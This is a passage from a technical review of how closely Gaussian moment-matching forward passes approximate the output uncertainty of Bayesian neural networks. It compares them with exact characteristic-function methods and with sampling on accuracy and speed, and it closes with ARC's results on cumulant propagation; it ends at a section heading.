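From the second hidden layer onwards, the pass approximates a non-Gaussian distribution with a Gaussian. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* notes that computing a network's exact output distribution is NP-hard, so some approximation is unavoidable. The size of the error depends on the network's width and depth, how uncertain its weights are, and whether the user cares about typical or rare outputs.

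### Why wide layers help

The central-limit argument for Gaussian pre-activations requires the sum to have many nearly independent terms, with no small group of them contributing most of the variance.

The number of inputs can therefore be misleading. If $v_j$ is the variance that input $j$ contributes to the sum, a better count is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}.$$

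With 500 equal contributions this gives 500, but if ten of the 500 inputs supply 90% of the variance, it gives about 12. The pass already computes every $v_j$, so this check takes almost no extra computation.

*Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* tested the argument on a network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, fitted to 500 points. At one input, the computed Gaussians for the two outputs closely matched the outputs from 20,000 weight samples, before and after training. The check after training matters more, because training can give many units similar weights, which correlates the terms of the sum.

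Theorists have also studied how quickly a network with random weights becomes Gaussian as it widens. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the distance between a Gaussian and the distribution of the network's output at one input, and *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives bounds for a broader class of weight distributions. These theorems describe networks at initialisation, whose weights are more like the prior than a fitted posterior. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites one extension to trained networks, but only for shallow ones.

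### How fast the error shrinks with the spread

A second argument for the assumption also applies to narrow layers. If the uncertainty is small, each non-linear function is almost linear over the range of likely inputs, so it turns a Gaussian input into a nearly Gaussian output.

By the error theorem from the second section, the error for an input of standard deviation $\epsilon$ falls like $\epsilon^4$ for moment matching and generally like $\epsilon^2$ for linearisation. The error is the largest difference in the average of any test function $h$ whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size.

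The proof expands $h$ in a Taylor series around the mean of a layer's output $Y$, and compares the average of each term under the true distribution and under the matched Gaussian:

1. The constant and linear terms cancel because the two means are equal.
2. The quadratic term cancels because the two covariances are equal.
3. The cubic term depends on the third central moment of $Y$. A Gaussian's is zero. The largest part of $Y$'s is the cube of a centred Gaussian, which also averages to zero, and the rest is of order $\epsilon^4$.
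4. The remainder is of order $\epsilon^4$ too.

Linearisation fails at the first step. Its mean misses a correction of order $\epsilon^2$ that comes from the curvature of the function.

To see the difference, we can compare the mean of $\sin(\sin X)$ with each approximation when the input $X$ has mean 1.

| Input standard deviation | Exact mean | Error of linearisation | Error of moment matching |
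|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.296 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.742 | 0.0039 | 0.000008 |

Making the spread ten times smaller cuts the first error by a factor of 76 and the second by about 2,700.

For a deep network, the error $\Delta_k$ after layer $k$ satisfies $\Delta_k\le C_k\Delta_{k-1}+E_k$, where $E_k$ is the new error from replacing that layer's output with a Gaussian and $C_k$ bounds how much the layer can magnify earlier errors. The error stays of order $\epsilon^4$ for any fixed number of layers, but the $C_k$ multiply, so the bound can grow very quickly with depth. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which the error falls, but not a useful estimate of its size.

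Its conditions also exclude most uses of the PFP. It needs smooth activation functions, which rules out the ReLU, and it assumes fixed weights. With random weights, each layer multiplies two random quantities, and the product has unbounded derivatives. The Taylor argument mostly needs finite moments, so it probably carries over, but the paper does not prove this.

The most restrictive condition is that the pass must keep the full covariance. Diagonal propagation invalidates the second step of the proof because the covariances it drops are of order $\epsilon^2$. With diagonal propagation, the PFP's error is therefore generally second order wherever the activations are correlated, the same as linearisation's.

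### ReLU units and the choice of distance

*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds the error of moment matching for the ReLU and extends the bound to networks of any depth. It uses a different measure of error, the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

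*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about which approximation is better. It proves that, measured by total variation distance, linearisation gives the best possible Gaussian for the output of a single ReLU, and moment matching gives a worse one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

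The two results are compatible, as a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shows.

| Approximation | Total variation distance | 1-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | 0.500 | 0.399 |
| Moment matching | 0.538 | 0.247 |

Half of the true distribution sits exactly at zero. A Gaussian with positive variance gives no probability to any single point, so total variation treats that half as a complete mismatch, however close the Gaussian lies to it. Linearisation scores better on total variation because it matches the other half exactly, although its mean is 0 and the true mean is 0.399. The next layer sums many such outputs, and the calculation there uses their means and variances, so the Wasserstein ranking is the relevant one for a pass through many layers.

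Both errors at the corner shrink only in proportion to the spread, much more slowly than they would for a smooth function. But as the spread shrinks, fewer units have inputs close enough to the corner to be affected, so the average error over a layer falls faster.

### Where the assumption breaks

In the step-function network from the second section, the matched Gaussian has exactly the right mean and variance, yet it assigns a 2.3% probability to an impossible event. Lowering the second unit's threshold from 3 to 1.9 makes the Gaussian underestimate instead. The unit then fires in half of all draws, but the Gaussian gives 18%. In both cases, the mean and variance do not determine the probability. A few hundred sampled inputs would reveal either error.

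Rarely active units cause a milder version of this problem in ReLU networks. Such a unit outputs zero in most draws and a sizeable value in a few, so its output is very skewed, and the skew shrinks slowly as more such outputs are added together. The table gives the skewness (0 for a Gaussian, 2 for an exponential distribution) of one ReLU's output and of the sum over a layer of identical, independent units.

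| Mean of the pre-activation, in standard deviations | Draws in which the unit is on | One unit | 50 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 16% | 4.1 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 12.3 | 1.74 | 1.09 |

In the bottom row, all 50 units are off in 32% of draws, so the sum has a large spike at zero. No real layer consists entirely of such units, but at an input far from the training data, a few rarely active units can account for most of the sum's spread, so the effective number of inputs is small even in a wide layer.

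The tails of the pre-activations get heavier with depth. A pre-activation with Gaussian weights is exactly Gaussian given the activations below it, but its variance depends on those activations, which differ between draws. A mixture of Gaussians with different variances has heavier tails than a single Gaussian, and the fluctuations in variance multiply from layer to layer. In a ReLU network with no biases and zero-mean Gaussian weights, a pre-activation scaled to variance 1 has an average fourth power of $3(1+5/n)^L$ after $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

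| Units per layer | 5 hidden layers | 20 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 3.1 million |
| 25 | 7.5 | 115 |
| 125 | 3.65 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 3.19 | 3.8 |

How far pre-activations depart from a Gaussian depends on the ratio of depth to width. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) describes nearly Gaussian pre-activations when the width far exceeds the depth and heavy tails when the two are similar. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves how heavy the tails can get under Gaussian priors. In layer $\ell$, the probability that a unit exceeds a large value $x$ falls roughly like $e^{-cx^{2/\ell}}$ for some constant $c$, which gives a Gaussian tail in the first layer and an exponential one in the second. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) describes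 the tails more accurately and confirms that they get heavier with depth.

These results use weights centred on zero, which is a hard case for the Gaussian assumption. If training has given the weights means clearly different from zero and small variances, the output is almost a linear function of the remaining uncertainty and much closer to Gaussian. In *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, Wolinski and Arbel (2022) instead construct activation functions and matching weight distributions that keep pre-activations Gaussian even in narrow networks.

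Published accounts differ on how much depth hurts accuracy in practice. Thompson and colleagues say that five layers are enough to distort DVI's predictions significantly. In the DVI paper's own test of five-layer networks, the computed output matched the sampled output well with 125 or 25 units per layer, but not with 5. A network with 25 units per layer and skip connections also matched. These comparisons were made by eye on a toy problem, so they cannot rule out errors in the tails.

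A Gaussian also cannot represent an output distribution with several peaks, like the two-peaked logits described earlier. Klein and colleagues list this among the PFP's inherent limits and expect it to matter more for larger networks and harder data. They suggest that the Gaussian assumption caused the accuracy loss on CINIC-10, but they don't report checking the shape of the logits there.

### An exact distribution for one layer

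Thompson and colleagues found a way to avoid the Gaussian for a single layer of random weights. Their network has ordinary layers first, then one Bayesian ReLU layer, then an output layer with fixed weights. The method, CF-Prop, carries each quantity's characteristic function, which for a random variable $X$ is

$$\varphi_X(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{itX}\big],$$

where $i$ is the imaginary unit. This is the Fourier transform of the probability density, so it contains the whole distribution. It is useful here because it turns sums into products. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the characteristic function of $aX+bY$ is $\varphi_X(at)\,\varphi_Y(bt)$.

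The inputs to the Bayesian layer are known numbers, so a pre-activation $z$ is a linear combination of independent random weights. Its characteristic function is therefore a product with one factor per weight. If the weights are Gaussian, so is $z$, and the product is $\varphi_z(t)=e^{imt-s^2t^2/2}$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $z$.

The next step is the ReLU. The unit is off with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$ and then outputs 0, where $e^{it\cdot0}=1$. When it is on, the average runs over the positive part of the Gaussian. Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{itx}$ gives another Gaussian with its mean shifted by $is^2t$, times the factor $\varphi_z(t)$. Therefore

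$$\varphi_h(t)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac ms\right)+\varphi_z(t)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac ms+ist\right),$$

with $\Phi$ extended to complex arguments. The slope of this function at $t=0$ is $i$ times the ReLU mean from the second section, and its curvature there gives the second moment. Moment matching keeps those two numbers and discards the rest of the curve.

The hidden units have separate weights and known inputs, so they are independent. With output weights $V_u$ and bias $c$, the output's characteristic function is

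$$\varphi_\eta(t)=e^{itc}\prod_u\varphi_{h_u}(V_u t).$$

A numerical inverse Fourier transform then gives the full density, with its skew and its tails.

The weights do not need to be Gaussian. For other distributions, the ReLU step uses a Hilbert transform, a standard integral operation computable with fast Fourier transforms. Thompson and colleagues closely matched 10,000 samples for Gaussian weights, for skewed weights with a few discrete values, and for a mixture of skewed bell curves.

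Training often does not require a density. For Poisson, Gamma and Weibull data, when the network predicts the logarithm of the mean or scale, the expected log-likelihood depends on averages of $e^{a\eta}$. The first two moments of $\eta$ do not determine these averages, but evaluating its characteristic function at $-ia$ gives them. CF-VI, the training method built on this, has an exact objective for those likelihoods and uses a lower bound for classification.

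### What the exact method shows about the Gaussian one

The first experiment applies several methods to the same trained weights, so it tests propagation alone. Thompson and colleagues trained networks with Bayesian layers of 8 to 256 units on the UCI energy data, 20 for each width. They compared CF-Prop, DVI and the truncated series of Wright and colleagues with sampled predictions. All three methods gave the right mean. DVI and the series put too little probability in the tails, noticeably in layers of 50 units, the usual size in regression benchmarks.

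At 128 units, the total variation distance between DVI and sampling was 0.017 on average over the test inputs and 0.064 at the worst one. So at the worst input, the Gaussian's probability for any event is off by at most about six percentage points. That is a small error for most decisions, but total variation measures absolute differences, so it can stay small when the probability of a rare event is wrong by a large factor. If the true probability is 0.001 and the Gaussian gives 0.00001, the distance may change by only 0.001.

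This test isolates the effect of the distribution's shape. With one Bayesian layer and a fixed output layer, the hidden units are independent and DVI's variance is exact. A deeper PFP would also have errors from dropped correlations.

A second test used a Bayesian layer of 32 units and 30 points from a noisy sine curve, with none between −1 and 1. Where there was data, all the methods matched the estimate from 100,000 samples. Inside the gap, only the exact method matched it, while DVI and the series understated the uncertainty. Since DVI has the right variance for the predicted value in such a network, its shortfall must come from the tails or from averaging over an uncertain noise level. The error matters because people most need an uncertainty estimate where data is missing.

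The largest failure was in a model that predicts the size of French motor insurance claims. The network had a Bayesian layer of only 16 units and a Gamma likelihood, which suits skewed positive amounts. Thompson and colleagues computed the probability of a claim above €80,000 while varying one feature, a claims-history score that is above 100 for accident-prone drivers. At a score of 140, DVI underestimated this probability by a factor of $10^8$.

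Sampling with 1,000 weight draws also gave a probability about $10^8$ times too small, and it matched the exact method only with $10^{11}$ draws. Both errors probably arise because most weight draws predict a moderate claim size, for which the Gamma distribution gives €80,000 almost no probability. Nearly all of the probability then comes from very rare draws with a much larger predicted mean. A thousand draws almost never include one, and a Gaussian with the right variance gives them far too little probability.

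The factor of $10^8$ comes from comparing calculations on a fitted model, so it does not show that such claims really are that common. The held-out claims give some independent support. CF-VI's log-likelihood was better than DVI's by a median of 0.069 per claim, and by 40.7 per claim on the largest 0.1% of claims. That 0.1% contributes about 0.04 per claim overall (40.7 × 0.001), so more than half of the overall advantage seems to come from one claim in a thousand. On the largest 1%, sampling did worse than DVI at every sample size from 10 to 100,000, even though DVI's Gaussian pass was a poor approximation there.

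On ordinary regression data, the advantage mostly disappears. Thompson and colleagues compared eight methods on eight UCI datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 50 units and 20 random splits of each dataset. The table gives each method's average rank, where lower is better.

| Method | Rank by NLL | Rank by prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| CF-VI | 2.75 | 2.75 |
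| DVI, diagonal | 2.75 | 4.38 |
| DVI, full covariance | 4.13 | 6.25 |
| Dropout, 100 samples | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Truncated series | 5.63 | 7.13 |
| Sampled variational inference | 6.63 | 5.25 |
| Bayesian last layer only | 6.88 | 4.63 |

Diagonal propagation ties with the exact method on NLL and beats full-covariance DVI on all eight datasets, although often by less than the standard error. Both DVI versions have two Bayesian hidden layers here, so the diagonal version ignores real correlations. Training through the pass probably compensates for this.

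The tie is not a clean comparison of a Gaussian with an exact distribution, because CF-VI has random weights in only one layer and predicts the noise with a separate, ordinary layer. CF-VI had a lower NLL than diagonal DVI on the energy data (0.62 against 0.99) and the yacht data (0.25 against 0.34), but a higher one on naval propulsion (−6.15 against −6.85).

The results are also mixed for the small output networks on a frozen image classifier, described in the section on losses. On CIFAR-100, CF-VI had the lowest ECE of nine methods, 3.1%, followed by sampled variational inference with 4.8%. On CIFAR-10, five of the other eight methods had a lower ECE than CF-VI's 2.5%. A Gaussian approximation to the last layer's weights had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, 1.3%, but the highest on CIFAR-100, 29.3%. An ordinary network without random weights had a slightly lower NLL than CF-VI on both datasets.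 So more accurate propagation did not reliably give better calibration.

CF-Prop cannot replace a deep PFP because it needs known inputs and independent units. A second Bayesian layer would receive random inputs that all its units share, so the units would be correlated and the product formula would fail. Thompson and colleagues call this the method's greatest limitation and consider it crucial for uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. A related problem is that if the ordinary layers underneath turn an unfamiliar image into familiar-looking features, the Bayesian layer's output will have a small spread.

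### Checking a pass against sampled weights

Anyone with a trained network can measure these errors directly. The check needs typical held-out examples, examples from regions with little training data, and examples unlike anything in training. An average over typical inputs alone can hide the worst errors, as the gap in the sine data shows.

For each input, the test draws many weight sets from exactly the distribution that the pass uses, including any rescaling of the weight variances. CVP's scales act inside the pass and have no counterpart in the weights, so they must be set to 1 for this test. With $S$ draws, the standard error of the mean is the output's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt S$, and the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2S}$, or more with heavy tails. With 10,000 draws, the mean is accurate to within about 1% of a standard deviation. Tails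 need far more draws, because estimating an event of probability $p$ to within 10% takes about $100/p$, which is 100,000 for an event of one in a thousand. If only the last hidden layer is random, CF-Prop can supply the tails without sampling.

Then compare the two sets of predictions in order of difficulty, starting with means and variances. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* uses two scores that separate wrong moments from a wrong shape. The first is the KL divergence between the computed Gaussian and the Gaussian with the sampled mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$:

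$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\left[\frac{\sigma_s^2+(\mu_s-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}-1+\log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_s^2}\right].$$

A value of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation that is wrong by about 10%, or a mean that is wrong by 0.14 standard deviations. The second measure is the Wasserstein distance between the computed Gaussian and the samples themselves, and it also responds to skew and multiple peaks.

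The last thing to measure, and the most important to the user, is how often the two methods lead to different decisions. They may choose different classes, disagree about whether to refuse to answer, or place a safety limit on different sides of a 99% interval. An error in the variance is harmless if it never changes a decision, however large it is, but even a small error can change one.

Two extra runs can locate the cause of a disagreement. The first run draws new pre-activations at one hidden layer from a Gaussian with the means and full covariance matrix of the sampled pre-activations there, then continues through the network with sampled weights. The second run does the same with the covariances between units set to zero. The difference between the original samples and the first run is the effect of the Gaussian shape at that layer, and the difference between the two runs is the effect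 of dropping the correlations.

None of this tests the weight distribution, because the samples and the pass both use it. Testing it requires data. One check is to score the sampled predictions on held-out data. If they are poor, a more accurate pass will not help. Another check, for regions where data are sparse, is to retrain without some range of inputs and see whether the sampled intervals widen there and contain the missing targets. Independent Gaussian weights often fail this test. On a small network, a slower method such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can provide a reference.

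| Score | Reference | Fault it reveals | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Sampled weights | Errors at non-linear functions | Wrong spread |
| Ratio of standard deviations | Sampled weights | Dropped correlations | Wrong shape |
| KL divergence between Gaussians | Sampled weights | Wrong mean or variance | Wrong shape |
| Wasserstein or total variation distance | Sampled weights | Skew, several peaks | Errors in rare events |
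| Ratio of tail probabilities | Very many samples, or CF-Prop | Understated rare events | Errors near the centre |
| NLL | Held-out data | Poor weight distribution or noise model | Errors that cancel |
| ECE | Held-out data | Average over- or underconfidence | Poor ranking of inputs |
| AUROC | Unfamiliar data | Poor ranking of inputs | Wrong scale of uncertainty |

The AUROC in the last row doesn't measure whether the PFP's variances are the right size. Multiplying every uncertainty score by ten leaves it unchanged, so a pass can detect unfamiliar inputs well while its variances are far too small. If the single pass has a better NLL on held-out data than sampling from the same weight distribution, two errors are probably cancelling, and they may stop cancelling on other inputs.

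## One complex pass against many simple ones

A single analytic pass is worth its complexity only if it gives a better answer than sampled passes can in the same time. Operation counts favour the PFP, but repeating the pass does not reduce its error, and running time depends heavily on how well the code is optimised.

### Operations and memory

Take a dense layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, and a batch of $B$ examples. The PFP needs three matrix products, or $3Bd^2$ multiplications. Sampling with $S$ draws needs $SBd^2$ multiplications, and it must also generate $Sd^2$ random weights, since all the examples in a batch can share a draw. If generating one weight takes as long as $r$ multiplications, the two methods take equal time when

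$$S=\frac{3B}{B+r}.$$

This is close to three draws for a large batch and one draw for a single example with $r=2$. A convolution applies each weight at many positions, so generating weights is a smaller share of the computation, and the figure is close to three even for one image. The count leaves out the activation functions, where the PFP computes an error function and an exponential for every unit, while an ordinary ReLU only compares a number with zero.

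| One dense layer | Mean network | PFP | $S$ draws, generated as needed | $S$ stored draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications per example | $d^2$ | $3d^2$ | $Sd^2$ | $Sd^2$ |
| Random numbers per batch | 0 | 0 | $Sd^2$ | 0 |
| Numbers stored for the weights | $d^2$ | $2d^2$ | $2d^2$ | $Sd^2$ |
| Numbers held per activation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Error | fixed | fixed | falls as $1/\sqrt S$ | falls as $1/\sqrt S$ |

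The last two columns assume that the draws run one after another. Running them in parallel saves time but multiplies the memory for activations by $S$. Storing the weight draws in advance avoids generating random numbers during each prediction, and this is easy for a small network. A fully connected digit classifier with 90,000 weights needs about 11 megabytes for 30 draws in 32-bit numbers. ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, needs 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 90 megabytes for the PFP's two numbers per weight.

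### The break-even number of samples

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of an output over the weights, and suppose that the pass gets the mean of that output wrong by $\beta\sigma$. The average of $S$ draws is typically wrong by $\sigma/\sqrt S$, so sampling matches the pass when

$$S=\frac{1}{\beta^2}.$$

If the pass takes as long as $c$ sampled passes, sampling for the same time gives an error of $\sigma/\sqrt c$. The pass is therefore more accurate if $\beta<1/\sqrt c$. This limit on its error is 0.58 standard deviations for $c=3$ and 0.25 for $c=16$.

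The standard deviation estimated from $S$ sampled passes has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2S}$. If the single probabilistic pass has a relative error of $\rho$, the two methods are equally accurate when $S$ is about $1/(2\rho^2)$.

| Error of the pass ($\beta$ or $\rho$) | Draws that match its mean | Draws that match its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
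| 0.03 | 1,100 | 560 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The number of draws needed to match the PFP can differ a lot between quantities from the same network. In the small network with two outputs, the PFP's standard deviation for the average of the outputs is 15% too small, so about 21 draws estimate it equally well. For the standard deviation of the difference between the outputs, six draws are enough. The PFP's means are exact in that network, so no finite number of draws matches their accuracy.

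A user who needs only the average prediction may not need many draws. Averaging $S$ draws adds $\sigma^2/S$ to the expected squared error. In the small network, 30 draws add 0.316/30 ≈ 0.011, which is small compared with the noise variance of 0.25. Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes more draws, and estimating tail probabilities takes far more.

With many simple passes, the spread of the draws gives an estimate of the sampling error, and more draws reduce it. The output of the single probabilistic pass doesn't indicate how large its bias is, and repeating the pass gives the same answer.

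### Computing the mean and variance together

Standard neural-network libraries have no operators for mean–variance pairs, so Klein and colleagues wrote them for TVM, a compiler that turns a neural network into machine code for a particular processor. They rewrote the variance rule in terms of second moments:

$$\sigma_a^2=\sum_j\left(\mathbb{E}[w_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]-(\mu_{w_j}\mu_{x_j})^2\right)+\sigma_b^2 .$$

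The product $\mu_{w_j}\mu_{x_j}$ is also a term in the sum for the mean, so a single loop can compute it once, add it to the mean, and subtract its square from the variance. For the output of the small network, the two variance terms are 1.04 × 1.199 − 1.002² ≈ 0.244 and 1.04 × 0.100 − 0.178² ≈ 0.072, which add up to the same 0.316 as before.

The TVM compiler normally gives each operator one computation and one output, so the mean and the variance would need separate operators, and the program would compute every product twice. Klein and colleagues extended TVM's summation so that one operator returns both. On a Cortex-A72, an ARM processor for embedded devices, the joint operator was faster than separate ones for every network they tried.

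The second-moment form also avoids conversions between variances and second moments. The ReLU formulas produce a second moment directly, so the dense and convolutional operators take second moments and return variances, while the activation functions do the reverse. The first layer is an exception because its rule uses the weight variances themselves. Max pooling takes and returns variances, so LeNet-5 needs conversions around its pooling layers.

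The second-moment form can lose precision when the weight variances are very small. Klein and colleagues start their sampled training with weights of mean 0.08 and standard deviation 0.0001. The second moment of such a weight is 0.00640001, and rounding it to 32 bits can change the implied variance by about 2%, before any error from the later subtraction. Comparing the results with those of the variance form on a few inputs can reveal such errors.

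### Tuning the code

Klein and colleagues tuned the code for the PFP version of the fully connected network (MLP) by hand, which cut its running time on a batch of ten images from 3.76 to 0.743 milliseconds on the Cortex-A72. The largest gains came from spreading the work over several processor cores and from unrolling short loops, which means writing out their steps to avoid the overhead of looping. Vectorisation, which processes several numbers with one instruction, more than doubled the running time when they applied it alone and helped only after they had reordered the loops.

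TVM can also search for a good arrangement automatically by generating many versions and timing them on the target processor. The search reached 0.742 milliseconds, matching the manual work, but automatic tuning made the special max-pooling operator about seven times slower.

Tuning changes how much of the running time each layer takes. In the tuned LeNet-5, the four ReLU layers took 27% of the running time, more than the two convolutions. Counting only matrix products therefore underestimates the PFP's running time in a small convolutional network.

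### Measured speed-ups on ARM processors

Klein and colleagues timed the three networks on three ARM processors, the Cortex-A53, A72 and A76, with batches of 1, 10 and 100 images. They compared the PFP with an ordinary network that they had also compiled and tuned, and with 30 sampled passes in Pyro, a Python library for probabilistic models. The table gives the A72 times in milliseconds per batch. The last column uses those times to estimate how many times longer 30 tuned ordinary passes take than one PFP.

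| Network | Batch | One tuned ordinary pass | Tuned PFP | 30 draws in Pyro | Speed-up over Pyro | Speed-up over 30 tuned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 598 | 3,936 | 19 |
| MLP | 10 | 0.186 | 0.742 | 735 | 990 | 7.5 |
| MLP | 100 | 1.13 | 5.18 | 775 | 150 | 6.6 |
| LeNet-5 | 1 | 0.242 | 1.38 | 744 | 540 | 5.3 |
| LeNet-5 | 10 | 0.754 | 10.0 | 1,196 | 119 | 2.3 |
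| LeNet-5 | 100 | 9.52 | 116 | 2,708 | 23 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 35 | 763 | 29,075 | 38 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 349 | 6,960 | 42,043 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 3,507 | 69,068 | 155,095 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The headline speed-up is 3,936 times, in the first row. Across batch sizes and the two faster processors, the average speed-up over Pyro was 1,648 times for the MLP, 248 for LeNet-5 and 26 for ResNet-18. The single-image cases dominate these averages. The paper gives no Pyro times for the A53.

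### How much of the speed-up comes from the method

Pyro took 598 milliseconds to run the MLP on one image and 775 milliseconds on 100 images, so most of that time must be fixed overhead, about 20 milliseconds for each draw. A tuned ordinary pass took 0.094 milliseconds. Part of the overhead comes from generating weights, but a network with fewer than 100,000 weights does not need 20 milliseconds for that. The factor of 3,936 mostly reflects the difference between a Python library and compiled code.

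For ResNet-18 with 100 images, arithmetic takes most of the running time, and the Pyro baseline is much fairer. Its 30 draws took 155 seconds, compared with an estimated 105 seconds for 30 tuned ordinary passes. The PFP was 2.2 times faster than the Pyro draws and 1.5 times faster than the tuned passes.

Across all processors and batch sizes, the tuned PFP took as long as 3.4 tuned ordinary passes for the MLP, 9.2 for LeNet-5 and 15.7 for ResNet-18. Thirty tuned ordinary passes would take about 9, 3 and 2 times as long as one PFP. These ratios leave out the time to generate weights, which could add a lot for the MLP on single images and very little for ResNet-18. Klein and colleagues describe 30 draws as the lower end of what reliable uncertainty estimates need. With 100 draws, the ratios would be about 29, 11 and 6.

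The PFP code for ResNet-18 probably has room for improvement. On the A72 with one image, tuning made the ordinary network 28 times faster but the PFP only 2.7 times faster, so the PFP went from taking 2.1 times as long as the ordinary network to taking 22 times as long. On a graphics processor, the CVP method of Wieczorek and colleagues takes as long as two to three sampled passes, even on the larger ResNet-50. If someone optimised the PFP's ARM convolutions to a similar standard, 30 ordinary passes might take ten times as long as one PFP.

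On CINIC-10, the converted ResNet-18 was 19 percentage points less accurate than sampling from the same posterior. For that network, 20 tuned passes with sampled weights take about as long as one PFP on the A72, and they should give much better predictions.

### Random weights in the last layer only

Most of the extra work disappears if only the last layer has random weights. Klein and colleagues built a version of ResNet-18 this way. Before tuning, it was about twice as fast as the fully random PFP. After tuning, it was 28 times as fast, taking 36 milliseconds compared with 1,025, which brought it close to the time of an ordinary pass.

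The table gives accuracy and then AUROC for recognising house-number photographs as unfamiliar, both in percent, for the version with a random last layer.

| Data | Sampled weights | Converted PFP | Fine-tuned PFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5 / 89.0 | 89.3 / 86.9 | 92.0 / 95.6 |
| CINIC-10 | 82.4 / 81.0 | 56.0 / 50.3 | 37.7 / 60.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned version was about as good as the fully random PFP. On CINIC-10, conversion lowered accuracy by 26 points and reduced detection of unfamiliar images to chance, and fine-tuning then lowered accuracy by another 18 points.

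Klein and colleagues again suspect the Gaussian approximation and the smaller number of random weights. But when only the last layer is random, the logits are exactly Gaussian and independent, so the approximation adds no error. A correct conversion should therefore keep the 82.4% accuracy.

The conversion multiplied the weight variances by 0.05, which leaves the mean logits unchanged. This could have caused a 26-point drop only if the predicted class depended heavily on the variances. A fault elsewhere in the transfer, such as in the batch-normalisation statistics, seems at least as likely. The same fault could explain part of the fully random network's loss on CINIC-10, so that loss is weaker evidence against the Gaussian approximation than it first appears.

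Sampling is also very fast when only the last layer is random, because the rest of the network needs to run only once. The last layer of ResNet-18 for ten classes has 5,120 weights, so 1,000 draws take about 5 million multiplications. The rest of the network has 11 million weights and uses most of them many times in a single pass. In this case the PFP has almost no speed advantage over sampling.

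Another option is to give one ordinary network several output layers and train those layers to make different predictions. Klein built these repulsive last-layer ensembles with the same compiler and reports that they had the fastest inference of the approaches tested in his thesis.

### A case where analytic propagation provably wins

Timings depend on the code, so they cannot show whether analytic propagation needs fewer operations than sampling for the same accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied this question for networks with fixed weights and random inputs, because in AI safety the probability of a harmful output may be too low to estimate by sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the standard that, in the time sampling takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, such a method must reach a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance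 of the output. This is the earlier condition $\beta\le1/\sqrt c$ in other notation.

Wu and colleagues at ARC proved that a method can meet this standard for wide networks with random weights, and beat it when the required error is small enough. The network has $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units, with fixed weights drawn from a Gaussian with variance $2/n$. The goal is to estimate its average output over independent standard Gaussian inputs. Sampling reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, each taking about $n^2$ operations, for a total of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

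The alternative is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are a series of statistics that starts with the means (first order) and covariances (second order). Those of higher order measure departures from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. An algorithm of order $K$ carries approximate cumulants up to order $K$ from layer to layer. Order 1 corresponds roughly to a pass with means and variances, and order 2 to a pass with full covariances.

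Under the theorem, for any fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in at most order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations, the same as sampling. If $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, a more compact version needs only order $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, $n$ times fewer than sampling. Both results hold on average over the random weights as $n$ grows, provided $\varepsilon$ does not shrink faster than every power of $1/n$.

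The factor of $n$ comes from comparing the two error rates. The order-$K$ algorithm has a mean squared error of order $n^{-K}$ and takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. Sampling needs $n^K$ inputs for the same error, which take about $n^{K+2}$ operations. But if the required error is slightly too small for order $K-1$, the algorithm must move up to order $K$, and it then takes about as many operations as sampling. For $K\ge3$, the compact version stores the highest cumulants in factorised form and saves another factor of $n$, so it takes fewer operations than sampling even in that case.

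The lowest order is the closest to the PFP. It carries a mean for every unit and one average variance per layer, and at large width it takes fewer operations than two ordinary passes. Its squared error falls like $1/n$, so the number of samples needed to match it grows in proportion to the width. This supports the idea that a simple pass with a few times the operations of an ordinary one can replace many samples in a wide network.

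### The experiments at width 256

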